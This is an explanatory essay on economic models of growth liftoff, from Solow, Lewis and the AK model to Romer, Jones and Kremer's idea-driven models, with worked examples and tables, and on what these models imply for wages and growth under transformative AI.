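# Economic models of growth liftoff and what they predict for transformative AI

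## What a growth liftoff is and how economists analyse one

A growth liftoff is a lasting rise in the growth rate of output per person. The best-documented case is Britain's, in the decades around 1800, when an economy whose people had lived at much the same standard for centuries began to grow and kept growing. Economists have modelled sustained growth since the 1950s, and some now use the same models to ask what would happen if machines did most human work. Their answers range from growth little faster than today's to unprecedented growth, and from sharply rising wages to wages near zero. Much of this variation comes from a few assumptions about how inputs combine in production.

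### The facts a model has to reproduce

Economists usually measure living standards by gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the value of a year's final goods and services divided by the population. *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, reports no persistent growth in England's GDP per person between 1300 and 1680. *Fruit of the Boom* (2026), a St. Louis Fed teaching essay whose data start in the year 1000, describes a British plateau of close to 800 years. People invented a good deal in that time, including the windmill and the printing press, but invention alone did not produce a liftoff. Renaissance Italy, seventeenth-century Holland and Sweden in its years as a great power all grew for a while and then stalled.

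Since then, growth of 1–2% a year has become normal in industrial countries. In the United States, output per hour worked has risen by 2.1% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). At 2% a year, output doubles every 35 years and grows about sevenfold in a century.

It is harder to date a growth liftoff than to see that one happened. British growth had begun to quicken in the late seventeenth century, but *On the Transition to Sustained Growth* (Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, 2023) puts the onset at 1812 for the United Kingdom and 1875 for the United States. The paper takes the steady decline in farming's share of employment after the Second World War and projects it backwards to the point where, in its model, everyone farms. The dates are therefore inferred from a model, though recorded growth in both countries does pick up after them.

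In 1961, the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor listed six "stylized facts" about growth in the industrial era. Output per worker and capital per worker each grow at a steady rate. The rate of profit on capital and the ratio of capital to output are steady. Profits and wages take steady shares of income wherever investment takes a steady share of output. The sixth fact is that countries grow at different rates. Many later authors drop this one, and economists call the other five the Kaldor facts.

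Kaldor presented no data for his list, as Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) point out in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*. They tested it on American and British figures since 1947 and found that it broadly holds. In their trend lines for the United States, capital is worth about 2.9 years of output and earns a gross return of about 11% a year. Multiplying the two gives capital 32% of income and leaves 68% for labour, which matches the labour share they measure. But growth has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, and the American labour share has fallen since 1990. The British share fell in the 1970s and 1980s, then recovered to about two-thirds.

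Some economists never accepted that these ratios are constant. Kraemer (2010) found that income shares fluctuate strongly over the long run and concluded that the main theories of growth and distribution rest on a doubtful assumption. Smith (2019) describes an early test on American data for 1900–1953, which found trends in most of the supposedly constant ratios, including the ratio of capital to output, but not in the wage share. Since 1990 the American pattern has reversed, with a stable ratio of capital to output and a changing wage share. In the second quarter of 2026 the labour share of the American nonfarm business sector was 52.8%, the lowest in a Bureau of Labor Statistics series that begins in 1947. (Herrendorf and colleagues used the corporate sector, so the two levels are not comparable.) By the third quarter the share was 1.6% lower than a year before, according to *Nonfarm Business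 Sector* (2026) in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database. A steady labour share is a fair first description of the industrial era as a whole, but it doesn't fit the United States well in recent decades.

### Production functions and growth accounting

A production function gives the output an economy can make from its inputs. The simplest version has two inputs, capital K (machines, buildings, equipment) and labour L, so output is Y = F(K, L). Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output.

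The marginal product of an input is the extra output from adding one more unit of it while the other inputs stay fixed. It normally shrinks as the input grows more plentiful, a pattern called diminishing returns. In the St. Louis Fed's example, one worker on an acre of land grows one unit of food, a second adds half a unit and a third adds a quarter, so three workers grow 1.75 units. Before 1800 most people farmed, so as a society's population rose on the same land, each additional worker added less.

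Land is a fixed factor, an input that investment cannot increase. Capital is reproducible, because an economy can invest part of its output in making more capital. Labour grows with population, but an economy cannot turn savings into workers as it turns them into machines. For most questions in growth theory, labour therefore acts as a fixed factor, like land.

In a competitive market, firms pay each input its marginal product. The labour share is the wage times the number of workers, divided by output, and the capital share is calculated the same way for capital. Under constant returns to scale, the two shares add up to one.

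These shares are also the weights in growth accounting, the method that Robert Solow introduced in 1957 to divide growth among its sources:

growth of output = (capital share × growth of capital) + (labour share × growth of labour) + growth of TFP

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth that the measured inputs do not explain. Suppose output and capital both grow by 3% a year, labour grows by 1%, and capital's share is one third. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of output growth and labour for 0.67, which leaves 1.33 for TFP. Solow applied this method to real data, and his results suggested that capital accumulation was not the main source of growth. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences takes this as the starting point of the modern literature.

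The method divides growth into parts but doesn't show what caused it. In the example, capital may have grown by 3% only because better technology raised output, which led people to save more. In that case, most of capital's contribution would have disappeared if technology had not improved. TFP covers everything the statisticians didn't measure, not only better technology.

### The elasticity of substitution

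How far capital alone can sustain growth depends on how easily it can replace other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another and buyers use 2% more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 2. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero. Economists call inputs gross substitutes if their elasticity is above one and gross complements if it is below one.

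Whether the elasticity of substitution is above or below one determines whether an input's suppliers earn a larger or smaller share of income as it becomes more plentiful. When an input becomes 1% more plentiful, its relative price falls by more than 1% if the elasticity is below one and by less than 1% if it is above one. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give two examples from consumer spending. Food is a poor substitute for other goods, so people spent a smaller share of their income on it as it became plentiful. Factory goods are a good substitute for handmade ones, so people spent a larger share on them as factories multiplied their output.

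A production function with a constant elasticity of substitution ε makes the effect easy to calculate:

Y = [aKᵖ + (1 − a)Lᵖ]^(1/p), where p = (ε − 1)/ε

If capital, labour and output all start at 1 and a is one third, capital begins with a third of income. Suppose capital then rises tenfold while labour stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, p is −1, and output becomes 1 ÷ (0.333/10 + 0.667) = 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. Labour's term makes up 0.667 of the 0.7 in the bracket, so labour's share is 95%. At an elasticity of exactly one, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), in which shares never change.

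| Elasticity | Output | Labour's share (from 67%) | Wage | Return on a unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 95% | 2.0 times | down 98% |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 67% | 2.2 times | down 78% |
| 2 | 3.0 times | 39% | 1.7 times | down 46% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 4.0 times | 17% | unchanged | unchanged |

Wages rise at an elasticity of 2 even as labour's share falls by more than a quarter of national income. A worker can earn more from a smaller slice, and arguments about automation often go wrong by treating the two as one. (With only capital and labour in the function, more capital never lowers the wage. Add a fixed third input such as land, and it can.)

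The gap between the rows widens as capital grows. At an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 1.5 times its starting level, however many machines people build, because the shortage of labour limits production. In the Cobb-Douglas case, output has no ceiling, but its growth slows towards zero. At an elasticity of 2, the return on capital never falls below a third of its starting level, so an economy that saves enough to more than replace worn-out capital can grow for ever on investment alone.

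*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) notes that most estimates put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at one or below. Capital accumulation by itself should then have stopped sustaining growth long ago. The standard explanation for why growth has continued is labour-augmenting technology, which lets one worker do what two did before. If this technology advances by 2% a year and people save enough, capital per worker and output per worker also grow by 2% a year. Neither input becomes scarce relative to the other, and their shares of income stay constant. This is how the textbook model reproduces Kaldor's facts.

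### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

During Britain's liftoff, growth rose from near zero to a roughly constant rate. Some models of AI instead predict a growth rate that keeps rising. Writers often call either path "exponential" or "explosive" without saying whether they mean a constant growth rate or a rising one.

Exponential growth has a constant rate. In double-exponential growth, the rate grows exponentially, for instance doubling every 25 years. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises in proportion to output, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 25 years, the next takes 12.5 and the one after that 6.25. The infinite series adds up to 50 years, at which point the equation gives infinite output. In the table, all three paths start at 100 and initially grow by 2% a year.

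| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 126 | 125 |
| 20 | 149 | 171 | 167 |
| 30 | 182 | 255 | 250 |
| 40 | 223 | 433 | 500 |
| 49 | 266 | 805 | 5,000 |

For thirty years the double-exponential and hyperbolic paths are too similar to tell apart in real data, but different mechanisms produce them. In an economy where machines can do everything, including building more machines, if each machine builds a fixed number of others per year, growth is exponential, though possibly very fast. If technology raises that number at a steady rate, growth becomes double-exponential. Hyperbolic growth needs a stronger feedback loop, in which extra output funds research and the research raises output by enough to make the next round faster.

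Physics rules out infinite output, so Trammell and Korinek interpret the hyperbolic equation as a path an economy might follow only until land, energy or some other limit that had not mattered before began to constrain growth.

### Two families of explanation

Explanations of a liftoff fall into two families. In idea-driven accounts, growth rises because people produce more useful knowledge, and it lasts as long as they keep making discoveries. Paul Romer built his models of the early 1990s on the fact that ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Every foundry can use the same recipe for better steel, for example. The economic historian Joel Mokyr tried to explain why useful knowledge began to accumulate when it did. He argued that earlier inventors ran into dead ends because nobody knew why their techniques worked, and that after the Enlightenment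 scientists and craftsmen began to correct and add to each other's knowledge.

In a capital-driven account, growth rises because reproducible capital accumulates faster or replaces an input that cannot be reproduced. The label covers both the claim that people began to save and invest more and the claim that new technology let capital replace a fixed factor, and the two are easy to confuse. In the worked case, higher saving gives an economy more capital within a single row of the table, where returns diminish unless the elasticity is above one. Substitution moves the economy to a lower row, where the same capital produces more. Solow's accounting is evidence against the saving claim but provides little evidence about substitution.

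*Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies the substitution claim to Britain, using 2025 estimates of English growth since 1250. Coal needs little land, whereas firewood and fodder for horses need a lot, so steam power freed production from its oldest constraint, the supply of land. The essay even argues that this would have been enough to cause the takeoff without any other gain in productivity.

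The two families overlap, since the steam engine was also an idea, but they differ on what happens after the invention. If ideas drive growth, growth lasts only as long as discovery continues, and wages keep pace with output when progress is labour-augmenting. If substitution drives growth, one sufficiently good invention can start a long period in which most growth comes from investment, and the owners of the input it replaces, which around 1800 was land, lose part of their share of income.

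Trammell and Korinek, whose survey the *Annual Review of Economics* published in 2026, define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. To meet this definition, AI must raise the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one and keep it there. The definition does not depend on how intelligent the AI is, so a program that doubled what every office worker could do but still needed the worker would not qualify, however impressive it was.

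## Capital accumulation as the first explanation, and how it was tested from the 1950s to the 1990s

Many economists in the 1950s attributed growth liftoff to saving. They thought a poor country stagnates because it invests too little, and starts to grow once it invests more. This is the simplest of the capital-driven accounts, and a planning ministry could apply its formula by hand.

### From saving to growth

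The formula goes back to Roy Harrod in 1939 and Evsey Domar in 1946. Suppose an economy needs v units of capital to produce one unit of output a year, so K = vY. If people save and invest a fraction s of output, capital rises by sY a year, which is a growth rate of sY/K, or s/v. Output moves in step with capital, so:

growth of output = saving rate ÷ capital-output ratio

With a capital-output ratio of 3, an economy that saves 5% of its income grows by 1.7% a year, and one that saves 12% grows by 4%. If population grows by 1% a year, output per person grows by 0.7% in the first economy and 3% in the second.

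Labour doesn't appear in the formula. Harrod and Domar assumed that each machine needs a fixed number of workers, which means an elasticity of substitution of zero. Harrod called s/v the warranted rate of growth, and he called the rate that the growing labour force allows the natural rate. Nothing in the model makes the two rates equal. If the natural rate is higher, there are too few machines for the workforce and unemployment rises year after year, and if the warranted rate is higher, machines stand idle.

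Leaving labour out seemed reasonable where it was plentiful. Lewis (1954), in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, wrote about countries such as Egypt, India and Jamaica, where family farms, docks and street markets had far more workers than they needed. He divided the economy into a capitalist sector, which uses reproducible capital, and a subsistence sector, which does not. Capitalists can hire as many people as they like at a wage above subsistence earnings (Lewis put the gap at 30% or more). They reinvest part of their profits in new capital, hire more people at the same wage to work with it, and their profits grow again.

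A small example shows how this affects incomes. Suppose each of 100 workers produces and earns 1 in the subsistence sector. In the capitalist sector, a worker produces 2 and earns 1.3, which leaves 0.7 in profit. Capitalists save half their profits, and nobody else saves.

| Workers in the capitalist sector | Total output | Capitalist wage | Profits' share | Saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 1.3 | 6% | 3% |
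| 50 | 150 | 1.3 | 23% | 12% |
| 90 | 190 | 1.3 | 33% | 17% |

Output rises by 73% while the wage stays the same. Workers gain only because more of them hold the better-paid jobs, and labour's share of income falls from 94% to 67%.

The last column interested Lewis most. For him, the central problem of development was how a country that saved 4 or 5% of its income came to save 12 to 15%. He believed that saving rose because profits had become a larger part of national income, not because people had become thriftier. The richest tenth did nearly all the saving, and "judging by the novels" the English rich spent about as freely on durable goods in 1800 as in 1700. A larger share of income going to rent would not have had the same effect, since landlords tended to spend their rents.

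Wages start to rise when the surplus labour runs out, but they can also rise earlier. As people leave the farms, each person who stays has more to eat, so employers must pay more to attract them. Wages may also rise because food becomes more expensive. In Japan, farm productivity doubled between 1880 and 1910, but higher rents and taxes took much of the gain from farmers, which held down industrial wages too. Even after the surplus has gone, capitalists can slow the rise in wages by investing in countries that still have surplus labour. Robert Allen later modelled a similar sequence for Britain, in which profits rose first and wages followed.

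The American economic historian W. W. Rostow gave the idea its popular name, the "take-off". In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) he described it as a period of two or three decades in which investment rises from 5% of national income or less to more than 10%. In his account, a take-off also required a fast-growing leading industry and institutions that could spread its growth to the rest of the economy. Rostow dated the British take-off to 1783–1802.

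### Solow's objection

In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Solow kept all of Harrod and Domar's assumptions except fixed proportions. If firms can use more capital per worker when capital is plentiful, the capital-output ratio varies, so the formula no longer works as a theory of long-run growth.

Let n be the growth rate of the labour force. Capital grows at the rate sY/K, so:

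growth of capital per worker = sY/K − n

When capital per worker rises, diminishing returns mean that output rises by a smaller percentage than capital, so Y/K falls. This continues until sY/K equals n. Investment is then just enough to equip new workers, and output per worker stays constant. (Solow measured output after the replacement of worn-out capital, so depreciation needs no separate term.) An economy that saves more still reaches this point, but later and with more capital per worker. If technology makes each worker more productive at a rate g, then n + g replaces n, and output per worker eventually grows at g regardless of how much people save.

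Take an economy with n of 1%, g of 2% and a capital share of one third. It saves 6% of its income, has a capital-output ratio of 2 and grows by 3% a year. Then its saving rate doubles to 12%.

| Years since saving doubled | Growth if the capital-output ratio is fixed | Growth in Solow's model | Output compared with the old path, fixed ratio | Output compared with the old path, Solow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
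| 0 | 6% | 4.0% | same | same |
| 35 | 6% | 3.3% | 2.9 times | 1.22 times |
| 100 | 6% | 3.1% | 20 times | 1.37 times |

The economy in Solow's model ends up 41% richer than it would have been without the higher saving. The adjustment is so slow that it could look like a liftoff for a generation or more, but the total gain is far too small to be one. With the same numbers, even Lewis's largest increase in saving, from 4% of income to 15%, would less than double output per worker, while a century of modern growth raises it sevenfold.

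Trevor Swan, an Australian economist, published much the same model in the same year. Dimand and Spencer recount in *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model* that Solow reminded his audience of Swan at a celebration of the fiftieth anniversary of his own paper.

In 1957 Solow applied his growth accounting, year by year, to the American private economy outside farming from 1909 to 1949. He measured output and capital per hour worked. He counted only the capital in use, which he estimated from the unemployment rate. Output per hour roughly doubled over the period. More capital per hour accounted for about one eighth of the increase, and the residual, TFP growth, accounted for the other seven eighths.

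The result is less damaging to Lewis than to the planners. Lewis counted knowledge and skills as part of capital. He thought that new techniques could not in practice be separated from the investment that brought them into use, and that his argument did not require separating them. Solow's data also came from a country long past its liftoff, so they could not show whether capital mattered more at the start.

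### When returns to capital do not diminish

Solow's own paper contains an exception. One of his examples uses a production function with an elasticity of substitution of 2:

Y = (a√K + √L)² = a²K + 2a√(KL) + L

The first term needs no labour, so a unit of capital always yields at least a². If s × a² is greater than n, capital and output per worker grow for ever. For example, if a² is 0.1 and people save 20% of their income, capital grows by at least 2% a year, faster than a labour force growing by 1%. If r is capital per worker, the wage is 1 + a√r and labour's share of income is 1/(1 + a√r). As r rises, the wage increases without limit and labour's share approaches zero.

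The AK model, which economists took up in the 1980s and early 1990s, goes further and drops labour altogether. Its production function is Y = AK, where A is a constant. Growth equals s × A minus the depreciation rate, so a higher saving rate raises growth permanently. The growth formula is the same as Harrod and Domar's, with A in place of 1/v, but K now stands for everything people can accumulate, including skills, so there is no fixed factor to run short. The AK model would also apply to machines that could build more machines without human help.

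Critics usually object that the model works only if the exponent on capital is exactly one. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls this a knife-edge condition, because diminishing returns eventually set in if the exponent is slightly below one, and growth turns hyperbolic if it is above one. The objection is correct in the infinite long run but weaker over any period that people care about. If the exponent is 0.9 and nothing else changes, capital must grow a thousandfold before its growth rate halves. With an exponent of one third, the rate halves before capital has tripled.

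A better objection is that the AK model was wrong about the industrial economies of the twentieth century. In 1995 Charles Jones pointed out that several rich countries had raised their investment rates since the Second World War without the lasting rise in growth that the model predicts. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that output tends to recover after a temporary shock, whereas without diminishing returns the loss would be permanent.

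### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union came close to being an experiment in forced saving. Simon's *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition* cites figures from the econometrician Brendan Beare showing that the Soviet investment rate more than doubled between 1950 and 1987. Growth fell over that period, although the Harrod-Domar formula implies that it should have doubled unless capital became far less productive.

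Economists disagree about why Soviet growth collapsed. The usual explanation was that the Soviet economy had relied on extensive growth, meaning more inputs instead of better use of them. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, objected that Japan and South Korea had also built up capital faster than output, without the same collapse. They blamed a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which meant that extra machines were of little use without extra workers. Saul (2017), in a replication titled *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, reports that they estimated the elasticity at 0.37, with TFP growing steadily at about 1.1% a year from the 1950s to the 1980s.

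Thirteen years later Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a mistake in Easterly and Fischer's equation. They had meant to let the pace of technical progress differ from decade to decade, but their formula also made the level of technology jump at the turn of each decade. Correcting the mistake raised the estimated elasticity to 0.75, with a much wider margin of error. In the corrected estimates, technical progress slowed from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s.

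If capital's share of income starts at a third and labour and technology do not change, the lower elasticity estimate, 0.37, means that adding capital can never raise output by more than 27%. With the higher estimate, 0.75, output can reach at most 3.4 times its starting level.

In *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008), Easterly and Fischer accepted the correction, changed their model and still found a low elasticity, though Saul notes that the new version also has technical progress slowing sharply. Saul's own estimates range from 0.37 to 0.40 with the CIA's figures for the Soviet economy, and reach 0.69 with output and labour data from the Conference Board, an American research organisation, in place of the CIA's. Several of the low estimates have a capital share parameter above 0.9, which is hard to believe.

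Beare concluded that almost nothing can be learned about the elasticity from the data, and that seems right. Soviet capital per worker rose steadily for forty years, and either a low elasticity or fading technical progress would have slowed growth gradually over that time. It is hard to tell the two apart from one series of falling growth rates. Whichever explanation is correct, high investment failed to keep growth up.

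### East Asia

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan were harder to explain for anyone who thought capital unimportant, because they had invested heavily and grown faster than almost any economy before them. In *The Tyranny of Numbers*, Young (1995) applied Solow's accounting to their growth, with much more careful measures of the inputs. He accounted for the rising share of people in work, their longer schooling, the movement of workers into manufacturing and, everywhere but Hong Kong, a steep rise in investment.

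After Young subtracted all this, little of the East Asian miracle was left to explain. TFP had grown at rates similar to those he found in some Latin American and rich countries over equally long periods. In Singapore, he estimated that TFP grew 0.2% a year from 1966 to 1990, while output grew more than 8% a year. Park and Lau (2015) call this explanation the accumulationist view and contrast it with studies that credit East Asian governments with helping firms absorb foreign technology and export.

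Paul Krugman popularized growth accounting in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), which compared Singapore with the Soviet Union of the 1950s. Singapore had raised the employed share of its population from 27% to 51% and investment from 11% of output to more than 40%. Krugman expected growth to slow because Singapore could not repeat either increase. He was applying Solow's argument to a country still in transition to its steady state.

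Chang-Tai Hsieh replied in 2002 with a different way of measuring the same thing. All output goes to somebody as income, so TFP growth must also equal a weighted average of the growth in what the inputs earn:

TFP growth = (capital share × growth of the return on capital) + (labour share × growth of wages)

If an economy grows only by accumulating capital, wages rise but the return on capital falls, and the two cancel out whatever the elasticity of substitution. In Singapore wages had risen a great deal, while the returns that Hsieh could observe in financial markets had hardly fallen. His estimate of annual TFP growth was more than 2 percentage points above the conventional estimate for Singapore and about 1 point above it for Taiwan. For South Korea and Hong Kong, his estimates agreed with the conventional ones.

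The two measures would agree everywhere if the data were consistent, since one equation follows from the other. Either Singapore's national accounts overstated its investment, as Hsieh suspected, or the market returns he used differed from what the typical investment earned. So the most quoted example of growth without productivity gains also has the most doubtful data. The evidence for South Korea is firmer. It accumulated capital heavily, and its TFP growth was respectable but not extraordinary by either measure.

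### A slower British liftoff

Meanwhile, economic historians lowered their estimates of growth during the original liftoff in Britain. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per head grew by 1.6% a year between 1801 and 1831. Their estimates were standard for years, but in 1985 Nicholas Crafts put the figure at 0.5%. Crafts and Knick Harley argued that older indexes gave too much weight to cotton, which had grown very fast but from a small base. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes their revision as showing that British growth rose gradually to a modest rate, with fast productivity growth in only a few industries. Some historians went on to doubt that there had been an industrial revolution at all.

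The revision contradicts Rostow's dates. In Crafts's figures, investment rose from about 6% of output in 1760 to 8% in 1801 and nearly 12% in 1831. It did roughly double, but over seventy years and mostly after Rostow's take-off had ended. The figures fit Lewis's account better, because he described a change in saving that took about a century. If labour and capital grew as fast as previously estimated but output grew more slowly, the residual attributed to productivity must also have been smaller, and inputs must have accounted for a larger share of growth.

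None of this showed that saving could sustain growth by itself. Capital accumulation can keep raising output per worker only while sY/K stays above n, which requires something to stop the returns to capital from diminishing. Idle workers can do this until they have all found jobs, and capital that readily replaces labour can do it indefinitely. In the economy Solow measured, better technology did it, but his model took technology as given.

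## Ideas, population and schooling: the idea-driven models since 1986

In the 1960s a few economists tried to explain technical progress, but their work attracted little attention. Paul Romer revived the question in 1986 with a version of the AK model in which K stands for knowledge. Firms invest in knowledge for their own profit, some of it spreads to other firms, and the returns to it do not diminish for the economy as a whole. Research on growth boomed. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, counts 49 highly cited papers on the subject from 1973–1983 and 266 from 1986–1996. But Romer did not have a precise account of how knowledge differs from machines until 1990.

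### Why ideas can sustain growth

Ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't keep others from using it. Machines, land and a surgeon's time are rival. Skills are rival too, even though they are a kind of knowledge, because a person who knows how to add can only be in one place at a time, and teaching a second person to add takes as much effort as teaching the first.

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) gives the example of a firm that makes computer disk drives. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 of them a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it doesn't need a second design. If it had also doubled its engineers' time to 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, it would have used twice as much of every input and produced three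 times as much storage. Doubling the rival inputs (the factory and workers) is enough to double output, so doubling the ideas as well more than doubles it.

These increasing returns remove the obstacle that stops growth in Solow's model. One more computer makes one worker more productive, so output per worker rises only if the number of computers grows faster than the number of workers. But a better spreadsheet program can help every office worker at once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and more people can produce more ideas.

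Non-rivalry also makes it hard to pay for research. If the firm sold each drive for what it cost to make one more, its revenue would cover the factory and the wages but leave nothing for the design. In Romer's model, inventors can charge more than that because they have a monopoly on their designs. They still capture only part of the benefit, because later inventors learn from their work for free, so the market does too little research. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model, a new product also destroys the profits of the one it replaces, so firms trying to take business from each other may do too much research.

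Growth in Romer's model depends on how much human capital (education and training) goes into research. A large population is not enough, and growth may never start if a country has too little human capital. By this reasoning, countries such as China and India could not rely on their huge home markets for growth and had much to gain from trade.

### Ideas get harder to find

In Romer's research equation, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by a fixed percentage every year, so doubling their number doubles the growth rate for ever. Charles Jones objected in the 1990s that nothing like this had happened. The number of American scientists and engineers in research had risen about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, and growth had not risen at all. He proposed a more general equation:

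growth of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ measures how productive they are. If λ is below one, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If β is above zero, each further 1% improvement takes more research than the last. Romer's version has λ = 1 and β = 0.

For A to grow at a constant rate g, the right-hand side must stay constant. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, L^λ grows at λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at βg. The two must cancel, so λn = βg and:

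g = (λ/β) × n

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. In the long run, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, so n is population growth. Research productivity, δ, doesn't affect the long-run growth rate, just as the saving rate doesn't in Solow's model. Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, so that technology improves by 1% a year. If a government suddenly doubles the number of researchers, growth jumps to 2%, falls to 1.3% within 23 years and eventually returns to 1%. Technology ends up permanently 26% better than it would have been.

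The best-known evidence that β is large comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors. They divided productivity growth by the number of researchers. They found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by a factor of 41. Farming and medicine showed a similar decline.

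In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu, a researcher at Epoch AI, puts their estimate of λ/β at about 0.3. A 23-fold rise over seventy years is about 4.5% a year, and multiplying that by 0.3 gives productivity growth of a little over 1.3% a year, roughly what the United States had. Such data determine only the ratio, so they can't show whether progress is slow because ideas are harder to find or because researchers duplicate each other's work, but the long-run growth rate is the same either way.

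### From people to ideas to food

For most of history, the supply of inventors depended on how many people the land could feed. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows whenever income rises above subsistence, until the larger population brings income back down. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) combined Malthus's argument with the non-rivalry of ideas.

Take land's share of income as one third, which Kremer considered generous. With the amount of land fixed, output is A × L^(2/3), where L is now the whole population, so income per person is A/L^(1/3). If technology improves by 1%, population can grow by about 3% before income is back at subsistence. Kremer assumed that it adjusts at once, which means that population always grows three times as fast as technology. He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever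 the size of the population, so technology grows at a rate δL. Putting the two together:

growth of population = 3δ × L

More people have more ideas, the ideas produce more food, and the food supports more people. This growth is hyperbolic because the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. In three sets of historical population estimates that Kremer used to check his results, each additional billion people goes with population growth that is 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points a year faster. With the lower figure and the 900 million people alive in 1800, the equation gives an infinite population in about 2022.

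Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a curve of this kind in 1960. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) recounts that von Foerster's team dated "doomsday" to Friday, 13 November 2026, with deliberately absurd precision. Instead, population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then slowed. Kremer's fuller model allows for this slowdown. If population takes time to respond to better technology, income gradually rises, and once people are rich enough they have fewer children.

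Kremer also found something close to a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. If people invent in proportion to their numbers, the largest region should have advanced fastest. He set the model's research productivity to match the Old World in 1500 and calculated what the model implied for the other regions.

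| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which covers 680 square kilometres, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order.

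That evidence is suggestive, but it consists of a single ranking of four places. The regions also differed in soil, climate and domesticable plants and animals, and those differences favoured Eurasia. The model underestimates the population of the Americas by a factor of six, and it matches the Old World only if research is several times more productive than the population series imply.

Kremer's history is also in tension with Bloom's evidence that ideas get harder to find. If they do, the population growth rate in the model is proportional to L^(1 − β/3) instead of L. With β at 1, population growth still accelerates, though less sharply. With β at 3, the value implied by a ratio of 0.3 when λ is 1, the exponent is zero and population grows at a constant rate. Kremer's own estimates of the exponent lie between 0.9 and 1.4, which would mean that ideas were hardly getting harder to find. A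 smaller land share would narrow the gap; at one tenth, the exponent is 0.7 even with β at 3. Research may also have become harder only recently, after inventors had made the easier discoveries.

### Was an industrial revolution inevitable?

Kremer's simple model explains population but keeps income at subsistence. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999, journal version 2001) lets income rise as well. In its simulation, people divide their time between work and raising children. As they get richer, mortality falls, while birth rates first rise and then fall. A fraction of output pays for invention, and the same fraction of workers are inventors. Jones uses this fraction to represent property rights broadly, including patents, prizes and royal patronage.

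Income per person can escape subsistence only if ideas accumulate fast enough to offset the shortage of land. In the research equation, this means λ/β must exceed land's share of income. Jones set λ at 3/4 and β at 1/2, which gives a ratio of 1.5 against a land share of one third, so his economy easily meets the condition. It stagnates for thousands of years and then takes off at about the right time, without any outside push. In this sense, some industrial revolution was inevitable. With the later estimate of 0.3 for the ratio and the same land share, the economy would narrowly miss the condition and never escape subsistence. Whether an industrial revolution was inevitable therefore depends on a ratio that nobody can measure for the distant past.

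To match the population record exactly, Jones let the fraction of output that goes to inventors vary between periods. Between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century, the number of new ideas a year rises by a factor of about 110,000. Population growth contributes a factor of 108, the help inventors get from earlier discoveries about 4, and better property rights, which raise the inventors' fraction, 245. Most of the increase in that fraction comes late, when it rises from 0.4% of output in the nineteenth century to 5% in the twentieth. When Jones kept it at its nineteenth-century value, the liftoff came more than 300 years later, so the timing of the Industrial Revolution was not inevitable.

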